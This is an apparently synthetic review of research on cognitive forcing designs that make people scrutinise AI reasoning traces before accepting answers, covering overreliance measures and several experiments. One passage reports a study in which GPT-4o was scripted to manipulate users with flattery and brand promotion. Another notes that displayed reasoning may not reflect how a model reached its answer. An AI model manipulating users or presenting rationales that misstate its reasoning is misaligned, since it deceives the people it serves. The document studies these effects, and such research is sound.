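# Cognitive forcing designs for reviewing AI reasoning before accepting its answer

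## What forcing designs are and how their effect is measured

A cognitive forcing design, or forcing design, is an interface feature that makes a person do some thinking before seeing or accepting an AI's answer. Designers hope to prevent mistakes like the one in this invented example. A shopkeeper buys lamps at €80 each and asks a language model what to charge so that 20% of the selling price is profit. The model produces a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that comes before the answer. In it, the model calculates 20% of €80 as €16, adds this to the cost to get €96, and checks that €96 minus €80 leaves €16, the required 20%. The arithmetic is correct, and the shopkeeper follows it line by line, finds the check reassuring and prices the lamps at €96. But the model took 20% of the cost instead of the selling price. A profit of €16 is only a sixth of €96, so she should have charged €100.

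Forcing designs aim to reduce overreliance, which is accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. They may also cause underreliance, which is rejecting an answer when it is right, and they take time and try users' patience. Reliance is appropriate when users accept right answers and reject wrong ones, so it improves only if they get better at telling the two apart.

### The clinical origin

The idea comes from emergency medicine. In *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003), the physician Pat Croskerry argued that thinking errors underlie most diagnostic errors in the emergency department, and that clinicians could learn to interrupt them by monitoring their own thinking. This approach rests on dual-process theory, which separates fast, intuitive, low-effort thinking (System 1) from slow, analytical, high-effort thinking (System 2). Emergency doctors could not work without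 fast thinking, as Ginsburg points out in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing* (2025), but it is also the kind that biases distort. For example, a doctor who finds one fracture on an X-ray may feel that the case is solved and stop looking for a second. A forcing strategy is a trained habit, such as always searching for another injury, that moves the doctor to slow thinking where fast thinking tends to fail.

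The evidence that cognitive forcing works in medicine is mixed. Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014), in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, reported a controlled but unrandomised trial with 191 medical students, 145 of whom took a 90-minute seminar on forcing strategies. More than three weeks later, 52% of the trained students and 48% of the others searched for a second diagnosis in cases that had one, a difference that chance could easily explain. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, randomised doctors and students to work with or without an on-screen checklist that they had to complete before moving on. The checklist group solved 2.8 of ten cases and the control group 3.1, again no real difference, though about three quarters of the 300 recruits had quit or given unusable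 answers. Other results are more favourable. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial by Jenkins in which mental health professionals trained in debiasing made fewer diagnostic errors on written cases. Staal, Hooftman and Gunput (2022), in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, estimated from 26 studies that various reasoning tools can bring small gains in accuracy. Norman (2016), in *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning*, argued that teaching people to recognise biases does not reduce errors, whereas helping them reorganise their knowledge reduces errors slightly but consistently.

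A trained doctor has to remember the strategy just when fast thinking has already supplied a diagnosis, whereas a program can hide the answer or demand a guess without relying on the user's memory. The failed seminar therefore has only limited bearing on software. The failed checklist is more relevant. Its users took about 8% longer than the control group, a difference that could be due to chance, and O'Sullivan and Schofield wondered whether people had simply clicked through it. Croskerry (2013) discussed forcing functions among the major debiasing strategies, and Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested the idea on AI-assisted decisions in a 2021 experiment.

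People also differ in how much they enjoy effortful thinking, a trait that psychologists call need for cognition and measure with a questionnaire. A forcing design demands the effort that low scorers avoid. It could help them most, because they would otherwise not check the AI's reasoning, or least, because they may complete the required steps without checking it. An effect averaged over all users can hide either pattern.

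### What readers miss in a visible trace

A careful reader who can see the whole reasoning trace could in principle check it unaided, which would make forcing unnecessary. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how well this works in practice.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, gave each of 800 online workers one moral scenario with a picture, a verdict, and a chain of reasoning written by GPT-4V, a model that handles images and text. They planted an error in some chains, left the others clean, and asked each reader whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. Readers flagged 69.0% of the chains with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also flagged 15.5% of the clean chains, so a missing step raised the rate by only about 24 percentage points. Readers who missed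 an error agreed with the verdict almost as much as readers of clean chains did (4.08 against 4.21 on a seven-point scale). The shopkeeper's trace is also missing a step, because it never establishes what the 20% is a percentage of.

These rates probably overstate how often ordinary readers notice errors, because a direct question about errors sends people looking for them. But Park and colleagues concede that some readers may have noticed a missing step and thought it too obvious to need stating. Readers flagged 50.4% of chains in hedged language and 40.5% of those in confident language. Those averages appear to include chains without errors, so part of the drop with confident language may reflect fewer false alarms rather than more missed errors, although the effect was strongest for missing steps.

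Readers can do far better on short traces that contain a definite mistake. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people, recruited in university classes, GPT-5's reasoning on arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats. The traces averaged about four steps, and some contained a single planted error. With plain step-by-step text, participants identified the faulty step 95.5% of the time and raised false alarms on 7.7% of correct traces. When the model first laid out a plan and then executed it, they identified the faulty step only 57.1% of the time and raised false alarms on 19.2% of correct traces. Yet slightly more people preferred this format overall than any other (26%, against 22% for plain text). Each participant judged each format only once in the error task, so the two percentages for each format together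 rest on at most 50 judgements, and the exact ranking is uncertain. Still, a product team that chose its display by user preference would have picked the plan format, even though participants checked it less accurately than plain text.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether people accept wrong answers, which is a different task from finding a planted error. The study used problems from the entrance examination for India's engineering institutes and recruited high-school graduates who knew some of the science but could seldom solve the problems. Participants were split into five conditions of 25 people, and each person reviewed eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong. Seeing the full reasoning trace did not help participants catch errors. Those who saw it with the answer accepted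 54.0% of the wrong answers, compared with 54.2% for those who saw only the answer.

The reason may be that participants took a trace they could follow as a sign of a sound answer. When they rated a trace helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, they went on to judge the answer correct 86.7% of the time and were right 55.8% of the time. When they rated it unhelpful, they judged the answer correct 35.6% of the time and were right 66.7% of the time. This comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers did not control which traces people found helpful, and R1's traces may well be harder to follow when the model is making a mistake.

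*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 752 people decided whether to hire candidates, first alone and then again after seeing a recommendation from Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the second half, they also had a rating of each candidate's personality, which the researchers told them the AI lacked. Their final decisions matched the AI's 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% when they saw a brief version and 81.7% when they saw a long one. The personality rating raised accuracy by 18.2 points in the group without reasoning and by 15.0 in the group with the long version. The effect is modest, and agreeing with the AI is not necessarily a mistake. But the reasoning led people to make less use of what they knew even though they had all decided before seeing the AI's view, which is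 itself a forcing design.

A trace need not reflect how the model reached its answer, which limits what a reader can learn from it. Palod and colleagues cite experiments in which models gave correct answers after nonsensical traces, and others in which the correctness of a trace was only loosely related to the correctness of its answer. They add that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users a summary instead of the raw text. Much of what people read is therefore better called a rationale, meaning any justification shown with an answer, whether or not the model used it to reach that answer. The chains in Park and colleagues' experiment were also rationales, since the researchers had edited them and paired them with both right and wrong verdicts. A reviewer can therefore find a faulty step before a right answer, or no faults before a wrong one. Someone who gets better at spotting bad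 steps will not automatically get better at judging answers, and may start to reject good ones.

### Four kinds of design

Designers have tried to get more out of the reader in four main ways, and the shopkeeper's lamps can serve to compare them.

In a withheld-answer design, the interface shows the reasoning first and hides the answer until the user asks for it or has worked through the steps. The shopkeeper would read that the cost is €80 and that 20% of it is €16, but would not yet see the final price. The software has to remove the €96 from the steps as well as from the last line, which is awkward when the trace states its conclusion early. The hope is that readers who do not yet know the answer will pay more attention to whether the reasoning supports it.

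In a commit-first design, the user records a judgement or prediction before seeing the AI's answer. If the shopkeeper works out €100 herself and then sees the model's €96, she has to resolve the disagreement. If she makes the same mistake as the model, its answer will seem to confirm hers, and she may end up more certain of the wrong price than if she hadn't worked it out first. The design depends on the user having some independent ability at the task.

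On-demand reasoning hides the reasoning steps until the user clicks to see them. It is the mildest of the four designs and arguably forces very little, because the user can accept the answer without opening them. The argument for it is that someone who chooses to open a step has a reason to read it. It also spares other users a long text they would have skimmed.

The last kind shows the user questions about the reasoning before she can accept the result. Asking "Twenty per cent of which amount?" would probably have saved the shopkeeper €4 a lamp. But to write such a specific question, a person or another program must first pick out a step that is likely to be weak. A generic prompt such as "Are you sure about step two?" is easy to produce, but users can easily answer it without thinking.

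### Measuring reliance

Whichever design a researcher tests, two numbers describe how people respond to the AI's answers. Let r be the share of right answers that users accept and w the share of wrong answers that they accept. Overreliance is then w, and underreliance is 1 − r. To get from these to the share of tasks that end with a correct result takes two more quantities: a, the AI's own accuracy, and s, the user's rate of success after rejecting an answer and working the problem out alone. Then:

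accuracy = a·r + s·[a(1 − r) + (1 − a)(1 − w)]

The first term covers right answers that the user accepts. The square bracket covers all the answers she rejects, right or wrong, and she ends up with the right answer in a share s of those cases. Wrong answers that she accepts contribute nothing.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a forcing design lowers w from 0.70 to 0.40, which would be a large success by the usual standard, but also lowers r from 0.95 to 0.85. Let s be 0.5. The effect on final accuracy then depends on how good the AI is:

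| AI's accuracy (a) | Without forcing | With forcing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56.3% | 61.3% |
| 60% | 64.5% | 67.5% |
| 75% | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 80% | 81.0% | 80.0% |
| 95% | 93.4% | 89.4% |

At a = 0.80, for example, the figure without forcing is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.5 × (0.04 + 0.06) = 0.81, and with forcing it is 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.5 × (0.12 + 0.12) = 0.80. Forcing breaks even when the gain from rejecting more wrong answers, s(1 − a) × 0.30, equals the loss from rejecting more right answers, (1 − s)a × 0.10. With s = 0.5, this happens at a = 0.75. Forcing adds five points when half of the AI's answers are wrong (a = 0.50) and subtracts four when one in twenty is wrong (a = 0.95).

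Researchers often give participants far more wrong answers than a good model would produce. Palod and colleagues made half the answers wrong because, with a nearly perfect AI, people who trust everything are right most of the time and all conditions look alike. But a study with many wrong answers also favours any design that makes people warier. Its overall accuracy figure will not carry over to a more accurate system, though its values of r and w may.

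The user's own ability matters as much. If s is 0.8, as it might be for an expert, the break-even AI accuracy rises to about 92%; if s is 0.2, it falls to about 43%. A novice who rejects an answer usually has nothing better to replace it with. The formula simplifies by treating s as one number, since someone confused enough to reject a right answer will presumably do worse afterwards than someone who has just caught a wrong one. It also counts all errors equally, although a hospital might willingly give up several right suggestions to stop one dangerous one.

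w can fall because the user has become better at telling right answers from wrong, or because she has become harder to convince and now rejects more of everything. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, helps to separate these two causes. It assumes that the user forms an impression of how sound each answer is, and accepts the answer if that impression exceeds a threshold. In this model, a user who discriminates better forms more distinct impressions of right and wrong answers, while one who is just harder to convince has only raised her threshold.

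In the invented figures, the forcing design lowers w from 0.70 to 0.40 and r from 0.95 to 0.85. Suppose a user with the same starting rates reaches w = 0.40 only by becoming warier of accepting any answer. If her impressions of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, the usual assumption, the theory predicts that her r drops to about 0.81. Most of the design's reduction in overreliance is therefore added wariness, with a small gain in discrimination. The difference r − w is a poor guide to that gain, because it rises from 25 points to 45 under the design but would have reached 41 with no gain in discrimination.

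The distinction can also change what a published result means. Palod and colleagues describe traces as "persuasive but not informative", on the ground that traces make people accept more answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures fit that description badly, because the trace raised acceptance of right answers from 60.4% to 75.0% and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Readers therefore got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The condition that Palod and colleagues favour, an explanation with arguments for and against the answer, produced acceptance rates of 67.7% for right answers and 46.9% for wrong ones. The gap between the two rates is about 21 points with either the trace or the two-sided explanation, but readers of the two-sided explanation were less ready to accept answers of either kind. Each condition had only 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of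 wrong ones, so the seven-point fall in accepted wrong answers is about the size of its standard error, and the trace's gain on right answers is only about twice that.

None of these measures includes the time and effort that users spend on being more careful. Researchers can time each decision, and they usually ask participants to rate their cognitive load, or the mental effort a task demands, on the NASA-TLX questionnaire. People who give up partway are harder to account for. An analysis of completed sessions excludes them, as it excluded most of the recruits in the checklist trial, and they may be the people who disliked the design most.

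## The 2021 experiment on three forcing designs, and a test that failed in psychiatry

By 2020, several studies had found that people accept wrong AI recommendations even when an explanation comes with them. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suspected that few people evaluate each explanation, because doing so is hard work. They thought people instead form a general impression of the AI's competence, which the mere presence of an explanation can improve, and use that impression to decide whether to follow its advice. If so, better explanations will not help much unless something makes people read them, and the researchers tested three forcing designs meant to do that. Later papers often cite this experiment and sometimes describe it wrongly.

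### The meals and the simulated AI

Each question showed a picture of a meal. The participant had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. They chose the ingredient to remove and then its replacement, each from a list of about ten. Random guessing would get the first choice right about 10% of the time and both right about 1% of the time.

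Buçinca and colleagues simulated the AI instead of training a model, to control how often it was wrong and in what way. On three quarters of the questions, it correctly identified the main source of carbohydrates. On the rest, it failed to recognise that ingredient and suggested replacing the second-largest source, which was always low in carbohydrates. For a plate of rice, chicken and carrots, for example, it might miss the rice and suggest a substitute for the carrots.

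The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised and four possible substitutes, with estimates of carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity for each. It was much simpler than a language model's reasoning trace and had no steps to follow, but anyone who compared the ingredients with the picture could find the error, because rice was missing from the list.

Finding the right substitute was harder. The researchers defined the flavour similarity of two ingredients as the number of flavour molecules they share divided by the number found in either. They then ranked substitutes by the harmonic mean of flavour similarity and carbohydrate reduction, an average that is high only when both are high. Only the top-ranked substitute counted as correct. People can't work out this ranking by looking at a plate, so the first choice, the main source of carbohydrates, is the fairer test of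 whether they noticed the AI's mistakes.

The researchers recruited 260 adults in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They excluded 49 who kept choosing to remove ingredients that were not on the plate, and 12 who had seen only exploratory designs that the paper does not report. The remaining 199 each answered two blocks of 13 questions, with a different interface in each block. In each block, the first question was for practice, and three of the other twelve came with a wrong suggestion.

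One interface had no AI. Two others provided ordinary AI support, which Buçinca and colleagues call simple explainable AI. The "explanation" condition showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. The "uncertainty" condition did the same, but added a line stating the AI's confidence when that confidence was low.

The three forcing conditions used the same suggestion and explanation but changed when people saw them:

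- In "on demand", participants saw neither until they clicked a button labelled "See AI's suggestion".
- In "update", participants first made their decision without help. They then saw the suggestion and the explanation and could change their minds.
- In "wait", participants saw the message "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds, after which the suggestion and the explanation appeared.

The update condition is a commit-first design. The on-demand condition differs from on-demand reasoning in later studies of language models because clicking revealed both the answer and the reasons for it, and participants who never clicked worked without the AI's help. None of the three is a withheld-answer design, since participants never saw the reasoning while the answer was hidden. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022),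 give the example of making users wait for an explanation. This could suggest that users already had the answer, but in the 2021 experiment participants saw only the meal while they waited.

### When the AI was wrong and when it was right

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, or between the two simple designs. The experiment therefore gives designers no basis for choosing between a button, a first guess and a delay. The paper mostly reports pooled results, and the table gives those averages. It does not separately report performance on questions the AI got right, but these made up three quarters of the total, so the other averages imply rough values.

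| | No AI | Simple explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main carbohydrate source, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found it when the AI was right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Both choices correct, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Both choices correct when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

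When participants chose an ingredient, cognitive forcing reduced overreliance on the AI from 64% to 48% (p = .003). The share who made some other mistake barely changed, at 27% and 26%, so people who stopped following the AI's wrong suggestion generally found the right ingredient rather than making a different mistake.

People without any AI found the right ingredient on 49% of these questions, and simple explanations reduced this to 8%. Forcing recovered only 19 of the 41 lost percentage points. Participants in the forcing conditions still chose the AI's wrong ingredient almost half the time, including on questions that many would have answered correctly alone.

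When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of answers that were correct on both choices from 3% to 9%, also a significant gain. But the share of people who followed the wrong suggestion on both choices fell only from 30% to 26%, which could easily be chance. A participant who noticed the missing rice still had to find the best substitute for it, and the AI's explanation covered substitutes for a different ingredient.

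Across all questions, forcing made no significant difference to either measure. In the calculated row, the gain on wrong suggestions is offset by a loss on correct ones. When the AI was right, participants found the main carbohydrate source about 72% of the time with simple explanations and about 67% with forcing. Finding the right ingredient in these cases is the same as accepting the AI's choice, so underreliance rose from roughly 28% to 33%. Vasconcelos and colleagues state as a finding of the 2021 paper that forcing reduced reliance on correct predictions. The claim is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it, and the estimated drop of five points has a standard error of about four, so the experiment doesn't establish it.

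If these estimates are right, forcing would not change overall accuracy in choosing the ingredient when the AI is right about 79% of the time, and would lower it with a better AI. The five-point loss is uncertain, so the true threshold could reasonably be anywhere from about 70% to 95%.

The same estimates suggest that participants became better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, not just warier. Under the signal detection model used earlier for the invented figures, wariness alone would have lowered acceptance of right suggestions from 72% to about 57% as acceptance of wrong ones fell to 48%. Acceptance of right suggestions seems to have fallen only to about 67%. The model fits this task only loosely, because participants chose from a list rather than simply accepting or rejecting a suggestion, but the result is encouraging for forcing.

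Participants working with the AI did worse than the AI alone under every interface. Someone who copied every suggestion would have found the right ingredient 75% of the time, but participants found it only 56% or 57% of the time. A person who follows the AI when it is wrong scores no lower than the AI does, so all of this shortfall must come from underreliance or plain inattention on questions where the AI was right and the participant chose something else. Buçinca and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to overreliance, but that explains only why participants missed chances to do better than the AI. A forcing design aimed only at overreliance would not address the larger loss in this experiment.

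Some studies test explanations by asking participants to predict the AI's answer from its explanation. Buçinca and colleagues argue that this task is in effect a strong forcing design, because it makes participants study the explanation closely. Such studies will therefore tend to make explanations look more useful than they are to someone who just wants to decide what to eat.

### What participants thought of the designs

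After each block, participants rated four statements on a scale from 1 to 5. They trusted the AI's suggestions slightly less with forcing than with simple explanations (3.72 against 3.91) and were slightly less inclined to use the system frequently (3.62 against 3.78), but neither difference was significant. They found the task about equally difficult under both (2.84 against 2.86). They rated the forcing systems as more complex (2.95 against 2.64), and this difference was significant. Working without AI scored clearly worse than either, at 3.13 for wanting to use the system frequently and 3.66 for difficulty.

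These averages show a mild drawback. But according to the abstract, people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and this finding made the experiment known for a trade-off between effectiveness and acceptance. The evidence for it is a set of correlations. Participants who trusted the AI less, or liked the system less, performed better when the AI was wrong. Those who found the task harder were also better at spotting the right ingredient on these questions.

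Such correlations do not show that people disliked a design because it worked. People who trust an AI will presumably follow more of its wrong suggestions whatever the interface, so trust and performance on questions the AI got wrong would be negatively related even if all the designs were equally popular. The experiment also cannot rank the individual designs by effectiveness or popularity, because designs within the same category did not differ significantly in either. It does support the weaker claim that forcing made the system seem more complex, and that the people who resisted wrong advice were, on average, not the people who most wanted to keep using the system.

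The ratings also don't account for time. The wait condition's 30-second delay per question could add as much as six and a half minutes to a block, in a study that took 15 minutes on average. Participants had reason to finish because they were earning a flat $2.50, with a $3 bonus for the best performer in each batch, but a person using an assistant at work or at home can just close it.

Buçinca and colleagues expected users to resist forcing for this reason. They propose that a system reserve its most effective forcing for the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision, and identify those cases from the AI's uncertainty and what is known about the user. This would spare people a lot of effort, but it would miss cases where the AI is confidently wrong.

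### Who benefits

Participants also answered four items from the need-for-cognition questionnaire, and the researchers split them at the median score. People who enjoy effortful thinking did much better overall, making both choices correctly 44% of the time, compared with 23% for the others. Buçinca and colleagues therefore regard them as the advantaged group. They ask whether forcing produces an intervention-generated inequality, in which a measure helps people on average but widens the gap because it mostly helps those who were already better off. Researchers often audit algorithms for unequal effects by race or gender, and the authors argue that interface designs should be audited for unequal effects too.

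When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people high in need for cognition (p = .002). Among the others, the share rose from 3% to about 6%, which was not significant. Forcing also significantly reduced overreliance on the choice of ingredient in the first group, from 77% to 57%. The drop in the second group, from 50% to 37%, was not significant. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing benefits people high in need for cognition more.

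That conclusion is uncertain. The effect was significant in one group and not in the other, but this doesn't show that the groups differ significantly, and the paper reports no test of that difference. The relative reduction in overreliance was 26% in both groups. The share who found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong also rose significantly in both, from 8% to 29% among people high in need for cognition and from 9% to 26% among the rest. The first group gained more only on both choices together, and its extra gain of five or six points is not much larger than the standard error. People who enjoy thinking may have been better at the second half of the task, which was choosing a substitute after spotting the mistake.

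Later accounts tend to drop these qualifications. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* and *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* both present the greater benefit for people high in need for cognition as established. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, a later pair of experiments on partial explanations, found that such people benefited more from AI explanations, which is a related effect rather than a replication of the first.

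With simple explanations, high scorers followed the AI's wrong suggestions more often than low scorers did (77% against 50%), though people who enjoy thinking might be expected to check more carefully. Low scorers made many more mistakes of their own (38% against 16%), which left them fewer chances to agree with the AI's particular mistake, so a low rate of overreliance can be a sign of poor performance.

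Dislike of forcing also came mainly from people who enjoy thinking. Their trust fell significantly, from 3.89 under simple explanations to 3.56 under forcing, as did their wish to use the system, from 3.75 to 3.44. Among people low in need for cognition, trust stayed at 3.93 and the wish to use the system rose slightly, though not significantly. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that this group might therefore accept stricter forcing and gain more from it. They did not test anything stricter, and it is equally possible that this group did not mind the designs because they found them easy to ignore.

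### Delay as a forcing design

The wait condition had a precedent in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019). In a series of online and in-person experiments, the researchers varied how long an algorithm took to respond while people made judgements in simple visual recognition tasks. When responses were slower, participants followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less. In interviews, participants said they used the time to think about the task and to compare their own way of estimating with the algorithm's.

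Buçinca and colleagues similarly hoped that a person would form an idea of the answer while waiting and then check whether the explanation supported it. But the earlier experiments compared good algorithms with bad ones. Someone reviewing a good model needs to notice when a mostly reliable model has just made a mistake, which is harder than learning that a model is generally poor.

A delay can also change behaviour without making people think more. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) found that people trusted algorithmic predictions less when they came slowly, but not human ones. People consider prediction difficult for humans, so they take a slow human forecast as a sign of care, but they consider it easy for algorithms and don't draw the same conclusion. An interface that makes the AI look slow could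 therefore reduce overreliance just by lowering trust in it, in which case people should also reject more correct answers. The finding that people followed good algorithms more when they were slow counts against distrust as the only explanation. Either distrust or more careful thought could have affected the results of the meal experiment, and pooling the wait condition with the other two makes their effects impossible to separate.

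With language models, users often watch the answer appear word by word. Someone who spends a delay reading the AI's words as they arrive has less opportunity to form an independent view than someone who spends it looking at a picture of a meal. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) reports that, in their votes on chatbot answers, users gave no detectable net credit for extra waiting on answers they saw being written, and that long waits made them less likely to keep asking. Users also judged answers that appeared all at once more harshly than the same answers unfolding on screen. These votes measure how much users liked an answer, so they don't show whether waiting made anyone more careful or helped them catch mistakes.

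### The psychiatric study

Buçinca and colleagues acknowledged that they had studied a single low-stakes task, but had "some confidence" that the results would generalise, because experts making serious decisions also rely on mental shortcuts. *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, a study of decision support in depression care, noted that nobody had explored how delaying AI advice, or deciding before seeing it, would affect psychiatric decisions.

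Shrika Vejandla and colleagues have since published such a test, on decisions about mental health emergencies, in *Impacts of Cognitive Forcing and Need for Cognition* (*Scientific Reports*, 2026). According to Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) in *AI Watchdog*, three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into 373 participants' decisions about psychiatric violence risk, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

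This summary shows two differences from the meal experiment. First, judging whether a person in a mental health crisis may become violent is a very different task from finding the rice on a plate. Second, Buçinca and colleagues counted how often people accepted individual wrong answers, while Vejandla and colleagues looked at bias, which is a pattern across many decisions.

Both could explain the failure. Participants could confirm the simulated nutrition AI's mistakes in seconds by looking at the picture. A recommendation about violence risk can't be checked this way, because the outcome lies in the future and a biased recommendation can look defensible in any single case. Exposing the bias would require comparing similar patients from different groups, and a design that makes someone think harder about one patient does not supply that comparison. Vasconcelos and her co-authors found a similar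 limit for explanations. In their five studies with 731 people, as Poonsiriwong and colleagues recount, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. If forcing also depends on easy checks, it should work for meals and fail for violence risk. This is an inference from the two tasks, though, and no experiment has varied how easy it is to check the AI while keeping the forcing design the same.

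The summary in *AI Watchdog* doesn't describe the participants, the AI or the forcing designs, so explanations based on them are more speculative. The participants may have been clinicians who trusted their own routines, or laypeople with no better judgement to fall back on. The AI may have been a simulation, like the one in the meal experiment, or a working model, and it may or may not have given reasons. The three interventions may not have been a button, a first guess and a delay. The study may also have had too few participants to detect a modest reduction in bias. If the researchers divided 373 people evenly among three forcing groups and one comparison group, each group would have had about 93.

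A separate experiment with a related task makes it less likely that forcing failed because participants lacked ability. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts to respond to mental health crises by calling for either medical help or the police. The experiment found no bias in their decisions without AI. When a biased algorithm recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. People can evidently show sound judgement in this kind of task without AI. If the same was true of Vejandla and colleagues' participants, and if one of the three designs made them decide first, then they would have made a fair decision and abandoned it after seeing a biased recommendation.

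In the emergency experiment, participants kept to their original, unbiased decisions without any forcing when the AI's advice was a descriptive flag instead of a recommendation. A flag gives people no ready-made answer to accept, so they still have to decide what to do.

In both the meal and psychiatric studies, results were weaker for people who scored low on need for cognition. Two studies that agree are stronger evidence than one, but "particularly among" low scorers could again mean that researchers compared a significant result with a non-significant one. The pattern still counts against the suggestion that people who dislike thinking would gain most from being made to think.

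Poonsiriwong and colleagues also found no clear benefit from forcing, this time with a language model. They randomly assigned 150 people to five groups and had them plan a trip and research a work presentation with GPT-4o, which the researchers had scripted to steer them with flattery, brand promotion and other manipulative tactics. Participants who received no warning or briefing followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations. Warnings that appeared at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%. When participants also had to write a response to the warning, which was the forcing element, they followed 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the other two figures. A briefing on manipulative tactics before the conversation did not significantly reduce compliance, with or without forcing. Each group had only about 30 people, so the nine-point difference between the two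 kinds of warning may be chance, or the writing requirement may have made the warning less effective.

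## Hiding the answer until the reasoning has been shown

The forcing designs in the meal experiment hid the AI's explanation along with its suggestion. A withheld-answer design hides only the answer, in the hope that people will read the reasoning more carefully. Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, argues without experimental data that AI tools should be "pre-conclusive", meaning that they help people reason but let people draw their own conclusions. Hiding the answer could also backfire, because a reader who follows a fluent argument to its end may accept the conclusion before it appears.

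### The "Final Answer" button

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that is the largest test of this design with language-model traces. The analysis covers 559 adults in the United States, recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. Each person solved ten multiple-choice logical reasoning problems in the style of the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). One problem asked which of five statements most nearly parallels Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common. Participants had to send at least one prompt per problem to an AI in a chat window, and could send as many more as they liked.

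The answer-only group (187 people) saw only GPT-5's final answer. The summary group (189 people) saw a short summary of GPT-5's reasoning, followed by the answer in the same message. The full-trace group (183 people) used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, because GPT-5 reveals only summaries of its reasoning. After watching the whole trace appear, they could click a "Final Answer" button to see the model's answer, or solve the problem without it. The researchers hoped this pause would lead people to form a tentative answer of their own.

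| Average | Answer only | Full trace, answer behind a button | Summary with answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' estimate of that number | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Enjoyment and interest (−3 to 3) | 0.73 | 1.32 | 1.31 |
| Task load (0 to 100) | 43.9 | 45.2 | 45.6 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 78.5 | 76.0 | 77.7 |
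| Length of session, in minutes | 43 | 51 | 59 |

The full-trace group solved 0.72 fewer problems than the answer-only group, a gap of about half a standard deviation and far too large to be explained by chance. Fernandes and colleagues had predicted that any trace would improve accuracy. Both groups that saw reasoning trusted the AI more and enjoyed using it more than the answer-only group did. Task load and usability did not differ significantly, so the questionnaires did not reveal the difference in accuracy. The sessions with reasoning took longer, partly because participants also had to rate the reasoning after each problem.

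All three groups overestimated their scores, the full-trace group by the most (2.44 problems, against 1.74 for the answer-only group). These two groups gave almost identical estimates of their scores and had almost identical average confidence in individual answers (81 out of 100 in both). The full-trace group overestimated more because it solved fewer problems and did not notice. Fernandes and colleagues instead take the difference as a sign that traces inflate people's view of their own performance. People who enjoyed the interface more also overestimated themselves more. The researchers suggest that enjoyment leads people to misjudge how well they did, but the influence could easily run the other way, since people who think they have done well probably enjoy the experience more.

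An earlier workshop report on the same experiment, *Explaining Too Much?* by Fernandes, Kosch and colleagues (2026), gives a larger overestimate of 3.16 problems for the full-trace group. The standard deviation was 6.31, which is implausible on a ten-problem test. The later paper excludes people who claimed more correct answers than there were problems, so its smaller figure is the better one to use.

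### When the AI is wrong half the time

The researchers chose the ten problems so that GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b each got five right, to keep a difference in ability between the models from distorting the comparison. Someone who copied every answer would therefore score 5, and any interface that makes people copy more will lower their scores towards 5.

Fernandes and colleagues think this is what happened to the full-trace group, and some of their data fit that explanation. Scores in that group varied less than in the others (a standard deviation of 1.21 against 1.46), as they would if more people were copying and ending up near 5. About 35% of the full-trace group and 28% of the summary group described using the chatbot mainly as a source of answers, but that difference is small enough to be chance and depends on how the researchers sorted free-text comments.

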